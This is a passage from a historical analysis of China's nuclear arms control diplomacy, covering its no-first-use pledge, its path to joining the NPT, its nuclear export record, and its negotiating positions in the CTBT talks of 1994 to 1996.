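China's later behaviour is the best evidence that it meant its no-first-use pledge. For decades it kept a small arsenal, even after it could have afforded a much larger one. Outside analysts have generally believed that for most of that time it stored its warheads apart from its missiles. This makes a surprise attack harder, because crews would first have to bring out the warheads and fit them, and an enemy might notice. Such a force better suits a government that expects to absorb an attack and retaliate later. China has also repeated the pledge for sixty years without adding conditions,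 including in *China's National Statement on Security Assurances* (1995).

China's small force and its separate storage of warheads and missiles could also have less reassuring explanations. China was poor and had few reliable missiles, so its force would have been small whatever its doctrine. The Communist Party might have stored the warheads separately to keep tight control over its generals. Storage practices can also change much faster than treaties, and recent changes in China's forces have weakened this evidence.

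Nobody can verify a no-first-use pledge the way inspectors can count launchers, because it concerns a decision that leaders would make during a crisis, and the same missile can strike first or second. The wording is absolute, but it leaves open what counts as first use. China might launch after its sensors reported incoming missiles but before any had exploded. If the warning was false, China would have struck first while believing it was retaliating. A conventional attack that was destroying China's nuclear forces would also give its leaders a reason to break the pledge, because waiting could mean losing the ability to retaliate. Read literally, the pledge would still forbid a nuclear response, but an American planner could reasonably doubt that Chinese leaders would keep it.

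Soon after the test, Taiwan's foreign minister told an American visitor that ordinary people there feared three small bombs could destroy Keelung, Taipei and Kaohsiung. Its defence minister doubted that American threats would deter Beijing's leaders, whom he considered irrational. China's no-first-use pledge has no exception for Taiwan. But it is less clear whether China's separate promise not to use nuclear weapons against states that have none covers Taiwan, because Beijing does not regard it as a state.

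Even early Chinese messages could sound looser than the formal pledge. Dawn reported that Zhou had told Japan's prime minister, Hayato Ikeda, in a letter that China would use nuclear weapons only in "legitimate self-defence", which could include responding to a conventional attack. But the letter also repeated that China would not use them first, so Zhou probably did not intend a loophole.

On balance, the pledge is good evidence of how China planned to use a small arsenal, but weaker evidence of what its leaders would do if they were losing a war.

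### The treaty drafts

China later urged the other nuclear powers to adopt its no-first-use pledge, a narrower request than its original one. In 1964 it had wanted the nuclear powers to promise not to use the weapons against each other at all. A later proposal quoted in *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* kept that goal but asked for no-first-use pledges in the meantime. In January 1994 China sent the United States, Russia, Britain and France a draft "Treaty on Mutual No-First-Use of Nuclear Weapons" and proposed early consultations, according to a Chinese government fact sheet (2004).

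Only Russia agreed to a version of this. In September 1994 the two countries promised not to use nuclear weapons first against each other and not to aim them at each other. Russia probably gave up less by agreeing than the United States would have, since Russia had no Asian allies that relied on it to threaten China with nuclear first use. That December the Chinese government (1994) assured Ukraine, which was giving up the nuclear weapons on its territory, that China's promise to states without nuclear weapons covered it too.

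The United States wanted only the part about targeting. Disarmament Diplomacy's *Christopher in China for arms control discussions* (1996) records that American officials proposed an agreement not to aim missiles at each other, which Winston Lord, an assistant secretary of state, called "primarily symbolic". China's foreign minister, Qian Qichen, said China would accept if the agreement also ruled out first use, because it would then have "real content". Lord said the United States could not agree to that. Neither promise would have been easy to verify, but only a no-first-use agreement would have contradicted what the United States told its allies.

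In July 2024 China published new elements for a no-first-use treaty in *No-first-use of Nuclear Weapons Initiative*, a Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs working paper for the parties to the NPT. The five nuclear-weapon states would promise not to use nuclear weapons first against another party "at any time and under any circumstances". They would also support a separate treaty protecting states without nuclear weapons. The no-first-use treaty would have no end date and allow no reservations. China said it would accept a joint political statement instead.

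The proposed treaty was narrower than China's own pledge because it covered only attacks on other parties. It would not have covered an attack on India, for example. It contained no verification measures and no rules on how states should store or deploy their weapons. A party could withdraw on almost the same grounds as under the PTBT, which China had denounced in 1963, but without the three months' notice the PTBT requires. A government planning to use nuclear weapons first could therefore withdraw just before doing so, unless negotiators added a delay.

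In the same paper, the ministry said that in 1964 China had also promised unconditionally not to use nuclear weapons against states that had none. But in the 1964 statement, China made only the no-first-use pledge unilaterally. It proposed the other promise as part of a joint undertaking for the summit to adopt. The two commitments largely overlap, because a country without nuclear weapons cannot use them first. They differ if such a country hosts the forces of a nuclear power that has attacked China with nuclear weapons. The no-first-use pledge alone would allow China to strike those forces with nuclear weapons in reply.

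In May 2024, before the paper appeared, Bonnie Jenkins, a US under-secretary of state, told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the United States had "questions" about China's existing call for a no-first-use treaty, according to *The NPT*, an article by the British anti-nuclear group Salisbury CND. China raised no first use again at the 2026 NPT conference.

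## 1965–1992: from rejecting the Non-Proliferation Treaty to joining it

China refused to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) for almost 24 years, but it now takes its no-first-use proposals to the treaty's conferences. The UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty's text on 12 June 1968. According to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), only Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, while 21 states, including France and India, abstained. Beijing had no vote because the government in Taipei still held China's seat.

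The next day a People's Daily commentator called the treaty "a big plot and a big fraud". In the English version in Peking Review (1968), the commentator complained that the United States and the Soviet Union could keep making nuclear weapons and opening nuclear bases, while other countries lost the right to make nuclear weapons for self-defence. The commentator also objected that the two powers had not even promised not to use nuclear weapons against those countries, quoted a saying that magistrates may burn down houses while common people may not light lamps, and judged the treaty even more outrageous than the PTBT.

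The commentator was right that the treaty contains no promise of non-use. The complaint that it restricted peaceful uses of atomic energy was weaker. The treaty affirms every party's right to civilian nuclear power, though it requires states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection. The commentator never mentioned that the treaty would class China among the states allowed to keep their weapons.

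### Why China attacked a treaty that favoured it

By 1968 China was already a nuclear power. It had exploded a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty's cut-off date made it a nuclear-weapon state whether or not it signed. Signing would have committed it not to share its weapons technology and to negotiate towards disarmament, without giving it any new weapons or tests. If Japan and other neighbours joined, China would also benefit from their restraint even if it stayed out.

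With the treaty, the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain also declared that they would help any non-nuclear party threatened with nuclear weapons. The People's Daily commentator said that this would turn such countries into "protectorates", and that a "nuclear umbrella" over India was part of an encirclement of China. The fear had some basis, since India had lost a war to China six years earlier and was most likely to want protection against China. It proved exaggerated because India never joined the treaty.

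Taiwan was another obstacle. According to the National Security Archive's *The Impulse towards a Safer World* (2008), more than 50 countries joined the three sponsors in signing the treaty on 1 July 1968. Taipei was among them, so Beijing would again have faced the "two Chinas" problem it had raised over the PTBT.

China's opposition to the treaty was also ideological. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002), a doctoral dissertation that draws on interviews with Chinese and American officials, quotes Zhou Enlai's claim in 1961 that nuclear war would become less likely if all countries had nuclear weapons. In 1963 the Chinese government argued more selectively that the weapons helped peace when socialist countries held them. Chinese leaders also blamed the superpowers for the spread of nuclear weapons, arguing that superpower arsenals drove threatened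 states to build their own.

Medeiros thinks that ideology mattered less than China's wish to build its own bomb without constraints. China's conduct after 1964 supports him, because it defended other countries' right to the bomb but declined to help them get it. In 1965 Chen Yi said it was "unrealistic" to ask China to help other countries make atomic bombs. China reportedly turned down a request for help from Egypt in the late 1960s and another from Libya in 1970.

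If latecomers reject only limits that keep them behind, China should have preferred the NPT to the PTBT, but in 1968 it claimed to like the NPT less. That counts against the explanation, although a denunciation made during the Cultural Revolution, when Beijing was hostile to both sponsors, is a poor measure of how much the treaty would have disadvantaged China. France also stayed out, although it too qualified as a nuclear-weapon state. In *The question of the non-proliferation of nuclear weapons* (1968), a confidential note written two months before the UN vote, the French Ministry of Foreign Affairs objected that the treaty would consolidate nuclear monopolies and legalise discrimination between states. Non-communist France thus shared two of Beijing's complaints. Unlike China, however, it promised to behave as if it had signed.

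### Entry into the institutions, 1971–1988

China joined the arms control institutions over the next two decades. Most of the dates in the table come from a white paper on arms control by China's State Council Information Office (1995).

| Year | Step | Obligation | What China had to stop doing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1971 | Takes over China's UN seat from Taipei | The UN Charter, which sets no nuclear limits | Nothing |
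| 1973 | Signs a protocol to the treaty that makes Latin America a nuclear-free zone | Not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against the zone's members | Nothing |
| 1978 | Attends the first UN special session on disarmament | None | Nothing |
| 1980 | Joins the work of the Conference on Disarmament | To take part in talks whose results need its consent | Nothing |
| 1984 | Joins the IAEA | The agency's statute, plus a promise to accept inspection as a condition of all nuclear exports | Exports without inspection |
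| 1986 | Promises no more tests in the atmosphere | A political promise with no treaty behind it | Nothing, as the last such test was in 1980 |
| 1988 | Signs a voluntary inspection agreement with the IAEA | To open civilian facilities of its own choosing to inspectors | Nothing in its weapons programme |

Only the 1984 promise required China to end something it was still doing. The Latin American protocol was China's first binding limit on its use of nuclear weapons, but it covered a region where China had no forces and no enemy. The protocol also made part of China's 1964 proposal a legal duty. In 1987 China signed similar protocols for the South Pacific.

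The early steps changed China's position in negotiations. The UN seat gave it a veto in the Security Council, and Taipei could no longer speak for China there. The United States and the Soviet Union jointly chaired the Geneva disarmament talks until the 1978 UN special session ended that arrangement, and China joined after its two rivals had lost that role. Wang Bingnan's 1963 complaint that a few powers were settling questions without China no longer applied.

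China's public statements changed more slowly. In 1978 the People's Daily was still calling the NPT a conspiracy to preserve the superpowers' monopoly, according to Medeiros. In early 1979 Deng Xiaoping criticised non-proliferation but did not advocate the spread of nuclear weapons. At the UN, China placed the burden of disarmament on the two countries with the largest arsenals, a demand it turned into formal conditions in 1982.

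### The end of atmospheric testing

China held its first underground test in 1969 but kept testing in the atmosphere until October 1980, seventeen years after the PTBT opened for signature. In March 1986 Premier Zhao Ziyang announced that China would hold no more atmospheric tests. It had not held one for more than five years, so the pledge gave up the option of resuming them but did not end an active programme.

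With this promise China accepted the main restriction of the treaty it had denounced in 1963, though it never signed the treaty itself. By 1986 it had exploded about half of its eventual 45 devices in the air and could continue its programme underground. This change is consistent with the idea that a latecomer resists a test limit less as it collects data, but does not prove it, because fallout had also become harder to defend, both abroad and to people living near Lop Nur. The promise was also less binding than the treaty, since China could have withdrawn it without notice.

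### The exports China promised to end

The 1984 promise mattered because China had become a supplier of nuclear materials. Medeiros lists sales from the early 1980s without IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting meant to show that nuclear material is not used in weapons. Argentina bought heavy water, which some reactors need to run on natural uranium, and several forms of uranium, some of it enriched to 20 per cent. Brazil bought about 200 kilograms of enriched uranium. South Africa, which was secretly building bombs, bought enriched uranium and 60 tonnes of heavy water. Even India, China's rival, received between 130 and 250 tonnes of heavy water from 1982 to 1987.

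Most of these sales were for money. The government was cutting its support for the nuclear industry, and the industry's companies negotiated exports through middlemen with hardly any official review. The middlemen may not have told the companies who the final buyer was. If Medeiros's dates for India are right, some deliveries continued for three years after China promised to require safeguards.

In Pakistan, by contrast, China was helping an ally to balance India. Medeiros concludes that China probably delivered a basic bomb design and some highly enriched uranium in the early 1980s. He relies on declassified American intelligence and on the testimony of Zulfikar Ali Bhutto, Pakistan's former leader, who described an unnamed agreement with China in June 1976 as perhaps his greatest achievement. One report traced the design to China's fourth nuclear test, in October 1966. In a secret 1983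 assessment, the State Department was firm that China had helped the weapons programme, but wrote only that the two countries had "possibly" cooperated on the design.

China may have learned from Pakistan as well. China's enrichment plants used an old, inefficient method, while Pakistan's plant at Kahuta used gas centrifuges, which separate uranium by spinning it at high speed. Pakistan had built the centrifuges from designs stolen in Europe. Chinese engineers who visited Kahuta could study a technology that China did not yet have.

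China's public position on non-proliferation was a poor guide to what it did. In the 1960s it defended the spread of nuclear weapons but refused to help Egypt get them. It later helped Pakistan with a bomb around the time it was preparing to declare that it opposed proliferation.

### What China received for its promise

Zhao made that declaration in a toast at the White House in January 1984. He said that China did not advocate or encourage proliferation, engage in it, or help other countries develop nuclear weapons. China had joined the IAEA nine days earlier, and its officials had promised that its nuclear exports would be for peaceful use, would be subject to safeguards and would not be passed on to third countries without China's consent.

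China wanted American reactors because it hoped to build 10,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 2000 and lacked the designs and factories to do so. American law required a nuclear cooperation agreement before companies could sell reactors to China. Washington suspended talks on one in 1982 because of Chinese exports and resumed them in July 1983. China announced that summer that it would apply to join the IAEA, and the two governments initialled the agreement in April 1984. China was a latecomer to civilian nuclear power, and it accepted limits on its exports that gave it a way to catch up.

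The exchange soon stalled. In June 1984, reports appeared that Chinese scientists had recently visited Kahuta, and Washington asked for further assurances. Premier Zhao, Vice-Premier Li Peng and the head of the nuclear ministry each repeated the promise in slightly different words. An American envoy then summarised in writing what he understood China to have promised, reportedly including an end to any help for Pakistan's weapons programme. Chinese officials would not sign the summary, though he said they had agreed to its contents orally. Congress approved the agreement in December 1985 but attached conditions. President Reagan would not certify that they had been met, so American companies still could not sell reactors to China.

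China did not withdraw its promises when the reactors failed to arrive. It had already made safeguards a condition of new nuclear agreements with Argentina and Brazil. But it still refused to join the NPT. Medeiros suggests that Deng, who was pushing through disputed economic reforms, could not risk such a visible break with Mao's policies.

### Why China joined in March 1992

France announced in June 1991 that it would join the NPT. In August Li Peng, by then premier, told Japan's prime minister, Toshiki Kaifu, that China had decided in principle to do the same. China acceded on 9 March 1992, five months before France.

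France's decision to join explains the timing well. Once France was in, China would be the only recognised nuclear power outside the treaty and could no longer present its absence as a shared objection to unequal terms. That summer France was also organising a meeting of the Security Council's five permanent members on arms sales, according to the Los Angeles Times (1991), so China had a growing interest in appearing as one of the five. But France's move would have had little effect if Beijing had still seen serious disadvantages in membership.

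Another motive for joining was to end China's isolation after the killings around Tiananmen Square in June 1989. Kaifu was the first leader of a major industrial democracy to visit since the crackdown. Telling him about the NPT decision was an easy way to reward the visit, particularly as Japan is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack.

China's nuclear exports were causing a scandal at the same time. In early 1991 American satellites revealed a reactor that Chinese engineers were building in the Algerian desert. It was not under safeguards, and its cooling towers looked too large for its stated power. China answered that it had signed the agreement with Algeria in February 1983, before it joined the IAEA, and that Algeria had promised to use the reactor peacefully. Algeria accepted inspection within days of this statement. The affair was less sinister than it looked, because China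 had given an American envoy a copy of the contract in late 1988 and his office had not passed it on. But the news broke while Congress was debating whether to keep normal tariffs on Chinese goods, and Senator Joseph Biden said China was becoming a "rogue elephant".

The Congressional Research Service (2002) counts NPT accession among the steps China took from 1991 to calm concern about its exports. Medeiros partly disagrees. He argues throughout that American incentives and threats shaped Chinese policy, yet he lists NPT membership as a change that American policy did not influence. This exception deserves weight because it runs against his own argument. But elsewhere he includes accession among the changes China made while Washington was threatening sanctions. The two views are compatible if Washington did not bargain for accession but Beijing still hoped that joining would repair China's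 reputation.

Status is a weaker explanation, because the treaty had offered China the same privileged position since 1968. But membership had become more useful, because the parties were to decide in 1995 whether the treaty would continue, and only members could vote. A US document published by the National Security Archive records a dinner in 1992 at which American, British and Russian officials briefed Chinese and French diplomats on preparations for that decision. Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (1968-1992)*, writes that arms control became an important platform for China's dealings with other major powers after the Cold War.

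China also had reason to value the treaty's limits on other countries. As early as the 1970s, Zhou had worried in interviews that Japan's growing economy would lead it to acquire nuclear weapons. The NPT committed Japan to having none while allowing China to keep its own. Medeiros reports that Chinese officials began to recognise such security benefits in the late 1980s and early 1990s. China probably joined because membership had by then come to demand little of it and was useful, and France's decision and China's isolation probably determined when it joined.

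### What the treaty required and what it left alone

Accession made two of China's political promises legally binding. China could not help any non-nuclear state make nuclear weapons, and it had to require safeguards when it sold such states nuclear material or specialised equipment. Pakistan counted as a non-nuclear state under the treaty. The treaty did not require China to give up any warheads, close any plants or cancel any tests. Peace Magazine records that China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May 1995, three days after the conference on the treaty's future ended.

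At that conference China supported extending the treaty indefinitely. In 1968 the People's Daily had objected that other countries were being told to accept the superpowers' monopoly "for ever". The State Council Information Office tried to reconcile the two positions by arguing that the extension did not entitle nuclear-weapon states to keep their weapons forever. But the extension did make the ban on everyone else permanent, and China was now among the states that benefited. China has since used the treaty against its rivals. Pacific Forum (2025) describes a Chinese campaign claiming that NATO's stationing of American nuclear weapons in Europe violates the NPT, and argues that the treaty's drafters worded it to allow such arrangements.

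### Exports after accession

The white paper of November 1995 claimed that China had "never exported sensitive technologies" such as those for enriching uranium. This is hard to reconcile with what is known about China's dealings with Pakistan, or with the Foreign Ministry's statement in November 1991 that a Chinese company had agreed to supply Iran with an electromagnetic separator. The ministry said the machine would make isotopes for medicine and research under IAEA safeguards, but Iraq had used similar technology in its secret weapons programme.

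Late in 1995 a subsidiary of China's state nuclear corporation sold 5,000 custom-made ring magnets to Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta for use in centrifuges. When the deal became public, the Foreign Ministry denied the sale, but the corporation admitted it and said the government had not approved it. Chinese diplomats argued that the magnets were not on any international list of controlled nuclear goods. The United States decided against sanctions after finding no evidence that China's central government had knowingly helped Pakistan's weapons programme. On 11 May 1996 China promised not to assist any nuclear facility that was not under international safeguards. Four years after joining the treaty, China had no rules covering such goods and lacked firm control over the companies that sold them.

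The NPT allowed civilian nuclear trade with Iran because Iran was a member that accepted inspections. In April 1995 Foreign Minister Qian Qichen told the Americans that no international law or agreement prohibited such trade. China nevertheless cancelled the sale of a small research reactor in 1992, shortly before a close vote in Congress on tariffs, and suspended the sale of two power reactors in September 1995. It cited technical and financial problems, but American officials believed that it wanted to protect relations with Washington. Because the NPT permitted these sales, American pressure explains China's restraint better than treaty membership does.

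Between 1996 and 2001 China issued export control regulations, joined a committee of nuclear suppliers and agreed to end nuclear cooperation with Iran. Medeiros found that by the early 2000s China's nuclear exports were few and under safeguards. Chinese assistance with missiles, which the NPT does not cover, continued. According to The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation*, China sold M-11 ballistic missiles to Pakistan in 1992, the year it joined the treaty, and Medeiros reports that ten years later Chinese firms were still helping the missile programmes of Pakistan and Iran.

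## 1994–1996: what China demanded in the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty talks

Negotiations on the CTBT, a ban on all nuclear tests, opened at the Conference on Disarmament in January 1994 and ended in August 1996. China had joined the NPT long after other governments wrote it, but it helped draft the CTBT from the start. *China and the CTBT Negotiations*, a summary from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, describes these as the first important multilateral disarmament treaty talks in which China took part from beginning to end. The conference worked by consensus, so China could block any wording it disliked, which it had never been able to do with the PTBT or the NPT.

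The CISAC page summarises a report by Zou Yunhua, who helped to negotiate the treaty for China. She was a senior colonel in the army's General Armaments Department, according to the author's note in her *Chinese Perspectives on the South Asian Nuclear Tests* (1999). Rebecca Johnson followed the talks from outside the negotiating room, reporting from Geneva for Acronym, a British disarmament group. Her *Unfinished Business* (2009) lists Sha Zukang, China's chief negotiator, and Stephen Ledogar, the American ambassador, among the people she interviewed. Neither woman was neutral, since Zou belonged to the army and Johnson had coordinated Greenpeace's work for a test ban until 1992. Acronym's unsigned reports give the most detailed account of what China asked for.

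By September 1994 the negotiators had a 95-page draft with more than a thousand pairs of brackets around disputed words. China was responsible for some of the disputes that were hardest to resolve, but each of the five nuclear-weapon states was trying to protect its own arsenal. France and Britain wanted to keep the right to carry out safety tests "in exceptional circumstances". The United States wanted to be able to withdraw easily from the treaty after ten years.

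### Very small weapon tests

The United States also wanted the five powers to agree privately that very small tests would not count under the ban. According to ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1995), the American limit was an explosion equal to 1.8 kilograms of TNT. Britain reportedly favoured 40 to 50 kilograms, Russia at least 10 tons and France 100 to 300 tons. These three wanted higher limits because they lacked the American equipment for learning from tiny explosions.

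China's draft prohibited any weapon test explosion "which releases nuclear energy", so the permitted nuclear yield was zero. ACRONYM thought China mainly wanted to prevent a limit of a few kilograms, which China believed would benefit only the United States. If the treaty had to allow some yield, China reportedly preferred a limit of several hundred tons, so its official position probably reflected its lack of technology more than principle.

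France, the United States and Britain accepted a zero-yield ban in August and September 1995, and President Yeltsin said in October that Russia would too. China's opposition to a higher limit was one reason. ACRONYM's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1996) explains that China's refusal of the 1.8-kilogram limit left Washington to choose between zero and a much higher limit. A panel of American scientists had meanwhile found that tests below a kiloton would do little to keep warheads safe, and France's return to testing in the Pacific had caused an international outcry. In March 1996 China withdrew its own phrase after recording an understanding that the ban had no threshold. In this case China, which had developed nuclear weapons later, asked for a stricter treaty than the leading nuclear powers did because it could not have made use of the small tests they wanted to allow.

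### Peaceful nuclear explosions

China's draft banned only weapon tests, and it proposed a separate article to permit peaceful nuclear explosions, for example in mining and construction. Sha argued that arms control should not hold back civilian science. He told the Conference in March 1996 that China, with its large population and few resources per head, "cannot abandon forever any promising and potentially useful technology". He proposed strict approval procedures and international monitors at the site to prevent misuse.

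The economic argument for civilian nuclear explosions was weak. The United States and the Soviet Union had both tried them and given them up, largely because of their cost and environmental effects. Russia's atomic energy ministry supplied Chinese scientists with data meant to show that they could be safe and economical in a developing country. But specialists had long argued that a civilian explosion could also yield data for weapons, and that inspectors could hardly rule this out. An exemption would therefore have let China legally keep gathering the kind of data the ban was meant to cut off.

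Almost every other delegation opposed the exemption. China defended it by citing Article V of the NPT, which promises non-nuclear states any benefits of peaceful nuclear explosions, although China had once denounced that treaty as a fraud. In response, 41 NPT parties led by Australia asked the 1995 NPT conference to state that those benefits had never appeared. A conference committee adopted this text despite China's arguments, but the conference failed to agree on a final report, which weakened the text's authority.

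Iran gave China some support in February 1996 by proposing a model treaty that would have allowed a peaceful nuclear explosion if four-fifths of the parties approved. Several delegations liked the idea because it would let China save face and they expected that no request would ever be approved. Japan, Canada, Australia and Germany feared that even an unused exemption would give the nuclear powers an excuse to keep their design teams and test laboratories at work.

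### The statement of 6 June 1996

On 28 May 1996 Jaap Ramaker, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the talks that year, put forward a complete draft treaty. The deadline for agreement was 28 June. Sha gave China's answer on 6 June, and the United Nations' *China Ready to Agree to Temporary Ban on Peaceful Nuclear Explosions* (1996) summarises it.

Sha again defended peaceful nuclear explosions but admitted that they were hard to tell apart from military ones and might harm the environment. He said China would accept a temporary ban on them to help finish the treaty on time, provided a later conference of the parties considered whether to permit them. He also withdrew China's proposed article on no first use and softened its position on intelligence data. He did not change China's position on ratification, and he insisted that inspections be a last resort.

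Other delegations welcomed the change but still wanted peaceful explosions kept out of the text. In the Conference on Disarmament's *Final Record of the Seven Hundred and Thirty-Eighth Plenary Meeting* (1996), dated 13 June, Canada's ambassador, Mark Moher, suggested that China put its view in a separate statement instead. Japan urged China to accept the ban without conditions. Sha answered that the concept was not a Chinese invention and asked why nobody had called for its removal when the NPT was renewed the year before, according to the United Nations' *Delegates at Disarmament Conference Regret Chinese Nuclear Test, Urge Restraint* (1996). The 41 states led by Australia had come close to calling for its removal.

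According to ACRONYM's *A Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty* (1997), Canada drafted the compromise that China accepted. Article I of the treaty bans every nuclear explosion, but Article VIII lets any party ask a review conference to consider "the possibility of permitting the conduct of underground nuclear explosions for peaceful purposes". The first such conference is due ten years after the treaty enters into force. If the conference agrees by consensus to permit such explosions, it must recommend an amendment that would "preclude any military benefits". A separate conference would then have to adopt the amendment with no votes against.

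So the ban that Sha called temporary is permanent unless every party present agrees twice to lift it. China had wanted the question to be on the review conference's agenda automatically, but a party has to request it. The treaty is not in force, so the ten-year wait before that conference has not begun.

### No first use and security assurances

China also wanted the treaty to include its long-standing proposals for a mutual no-first-use pledge and security assurances, which are promises not to use or threaten to use nuclear weapons against states that have none. It sought both a separate article on these proposals and a paragraph in the preamble.

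Sha linked these promises to testing on 13 June, when he said that China found it necessary to conduct a very small number of tests until other countries agreed to ban first use. This makes some sense, because a state that fears a nuclear attack has more use for tests than one with a credible promise that it won't be attacked. But a promise on paper would have done little to remove the fear, and China could hardly have expected to get one, since the other four nuclear-weapon states opposed the language throughout. Many non-nuclear states liked the idea of security assurances but thought they didn't belong in a test ban.

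China dropped the separate article on 6 June, which Sha presented as a gesture of flexibility. The final preamble mentions neither promise. Earlier, on 5 September 1995, China had given up its demand for language on the "complete prohibition and thorough destruction" of nuclear weapons and accepted a reference to elimination as the "ultimate goal". It seems to have treated all this wording as something it could trade.

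China also proposed articles on the right to civilian nuclear energy and on the treaty's relation to earlier agreements. Some delegates suspected that China would use the second to defend peaceful nuclear explosions, which the NPT had allowed. The treaty has no such article, but a sentence in Article IV requires parties to carry it out without hampering the development of peaceful atomic energy.

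### Intelligence data and the monitoring network

Verification raised a different problem for China, as the weaker state. The United States had far more national technical means (a country's own satellites, sensors and other methods of watching what others do). If American data could justify an inspection in China, Washington could accuse Beijing with evidence that few others could check, and Beijing had much less evidence to use in return.

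China therefore wanted inspections to rest only on an international monitoring system whose data every party could see. Sha called that system "relatively objective and just" and said that allowing national data would put most parties in "an extremely unequal position". China, Pakistan and several non-aligned states also worried that allowing such data would legitimize spying. On 5 September 1995 China flatly rejected a French compromise that would have set a stricter voting requirement for inspections based on national data than for those based on international data.

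The United States called the issue a "treaty breaker". The Pentagon and the intelligence agencies had hinted that they would refuse to certify the treaty as verifiable if they could not use their own information, and the Senate would then be unlikely to approve it. American and Russian negotiators also argued that a country that cheated could study the known international sensors and plan around them, but could not be sure what another country's satellites might detect.

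On 6 June Sha conceded that national technical means might play a supplementary role if the data were technical, reliable, verifiable and lawfully obtained. He ruled out "human intelligence", or reports from spies and informants. The treaty draws roughly the same distinction. A country may base an inspection request on international data, on "any relevant technical information" from national technical means, or on both. It must have gathered the national data in line with international law, including respect for other states' sovereignty. Russia understood this condition to exclude espionage. But the treaty does not limit national data to a supporting role, so China lost its main point. On 14 August Ramaker added assurances that inspections had to rest on objective information and that the text had safeguards against abuse.

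With Pakistan's support, China also asked that the international monitoring system include a dedicated network of satellites and of sensors that detect the electromagnetic pulse from a nuclear explosion, to cover explosions in the atmosphere. Everyone agreed that satellite information was useful, but most governments did not want to pay for a new network. The parties were to share the system's costs on the United Nations scale, under which richer countries pay more, so a common network would have given China access to satellite data largely at other countries' expense.

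ACRONYM argued in 1995 that national data could clear up a suspicious event and so make an inspection less likely, which China said it wanted. It also argued that existing satellites could do the same job as the new ones for much less money. The criticism is fair on efficiency but does not address China's complaint about equality, since using American satellites would save the parties money only if they could trust what Washington chose to show them. China also questioned the usefulness of monitoring noble gases, which can leak from an underground test. Its own tests had all been underground since 1980, so its preferences on sensors were not only about better verification.

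The treaty provides for 50 primary and 120 auxiliary seismic stations, 80 stations to detect radioactive particles, 11 underwater listening stations and 60 that pick up low-frequency sound in the air. Forty of the radioactive-particle stations also detect noble gases. The treaty left out the satellites and pulse sensors that China wanted. Under Article IV the parties promise to study both, but adding either would require a formal amendment, which any party could block. The treaty does give all parties "equal, open, convenient and timely access" to the system's stored data, as China and many poorer countries had wanted.

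### How many votes an inspection would need

The dispute over inspections lasted longest. Sensors can locate a tremor, but inspectors may have to visit the site to establish that a nuclear explosion caused it. A group of experts advised the Conference that some of the evidence, including aftershocks and escaping radioactive gases, would no longer be detectable after about a month.

The United States therefore wanted inspections to start almost automatically. It preferred a "red light" procedure, under which a team would go unless a majority of the treaty's Executive Council voted to stop it. China wanted a "green light" procedure, under which a team would go only if a large majority approved. China said it feared that countries would use inspections to harass it or to spy on military sites. Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel had similar worries.

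Ramaker's draft of 28 May required approval by a simple majority, or 26 of the Council's 51 members. The Americans thought even this too strict but were willing to accept it. Sha called it unacceptable. He pointed out that the Council decided other matters of substance under the treaty by a two-thirds majority, or 34 votes, and argued that sending inspectors into a country was also a matter of substance.

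In June, Britain, France, Russia and China were willing to accept a three-fifths majority, but the United States refused. Ramaker left the simple majority in his final text of 28 June and declared the negotiations over, and the United States insisted that nobody reopen the text. Yet in early August American and Chinese negotiators held intensive talks on this provision only. Sha made clear that China could not sign without a change. The other nuclear powers also pressed the United States, and it gave way.

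The treaty requires "at least 30 affirmative votes" to approve an inspection, four more than the draft and four fewer than two-thirds. Because only votes in favour count, an abstention or an absence has the same effect as a vote against. The Council has ten seats for North America and western Europe and seven for eastern Europe. Even if all 17 backed an inspection of China, it would still need 13 votes from Africa, Latin America, the Middle East and the rest of Asia. Under the draft, it would have needed nine.

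The rules on timing are less favourable to the country under suspicion. The Council must decide within 96 hours of a request, and the team must arrive within six days of it. The inspection continues past 25 days unless a majority votes to end it. China therefore succeeded mainly in making inspections harder to start, and it also gained penalties for frivolous requests and protection for sensitive sites, which other countries also wanted.

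By then China had accepted Ramaker's wording on national technical means, and Sha had said in June that the evidence for an inspection and the vote to approve it had to be settled together. The two results work as a bargain, whether or not anyone called them that. The United States may bring its satellite data to the Council, but it has to persuade 30 members to approve an inspection.

Ramaker listed the change among a set of "procedural" modifications, although it was the only substantive one he made to the June text. Thirteen non-aligned countries had tried to reopen the preamble in July, and he had not changed a word of it. Several of them had a veto in the Conference, as China did, but China had more influence because it had nuclear weapons, and a test ban without one of the five nuclear powers would have been worth much less to the others.

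### Which states had to ratify

China wanted the treaty to enter into force only after every state able to conduct a nuclear explosion had joined, which in practice meant the five recognised powers plus India, Israel and Pakistan. Sha said on 6 June that China opposed any "waiver clause" that would let other countries bring the treaty into force without them.

China had an interest in this rule. If the treaty took effect without India, China would be bound while its rival could still develop weapons by testing. But Russia and Britain insisted on the rule just as firmly, and Pakistan and Egypt agreed with them. By the end, the United States, France and most other delegations wanted more flexibility, because a strict rule would let one government hold up the treaty for everyone.

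The negotiators then had to find a list that included the eight states without appearing to single them out. When Britain suggested a formula that covered only those eight, China objected along with India and Israel, although the formula would have given China what it wanted. In May Ramaker tried a list of 37 countries that were to host certain monitoring stations or laboratories, and India responded by withdrawing its stations. On 20 June he proposed a fallback that would have let the countries that had ratified bring the treaty into force without the rest after five years, but Russia and Britain rejected it.

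His final text names 44 states, all members of the Conference on Disarmament that had nuclear power or research reactors on IAEA lists. In *Oral History Interview with Sha Zukang* (2016), Sha defended the choice as based on science and technical data. The data were real, but ACRONYM reasonably called such lists thin camouflage for the eight. Article XIV requires all 44 to ratify before the treaty can enter into force. If any have not done so after three years, the states that have ratified can meet to discuss how to speed up ratification, but they cannot waive the requirement.

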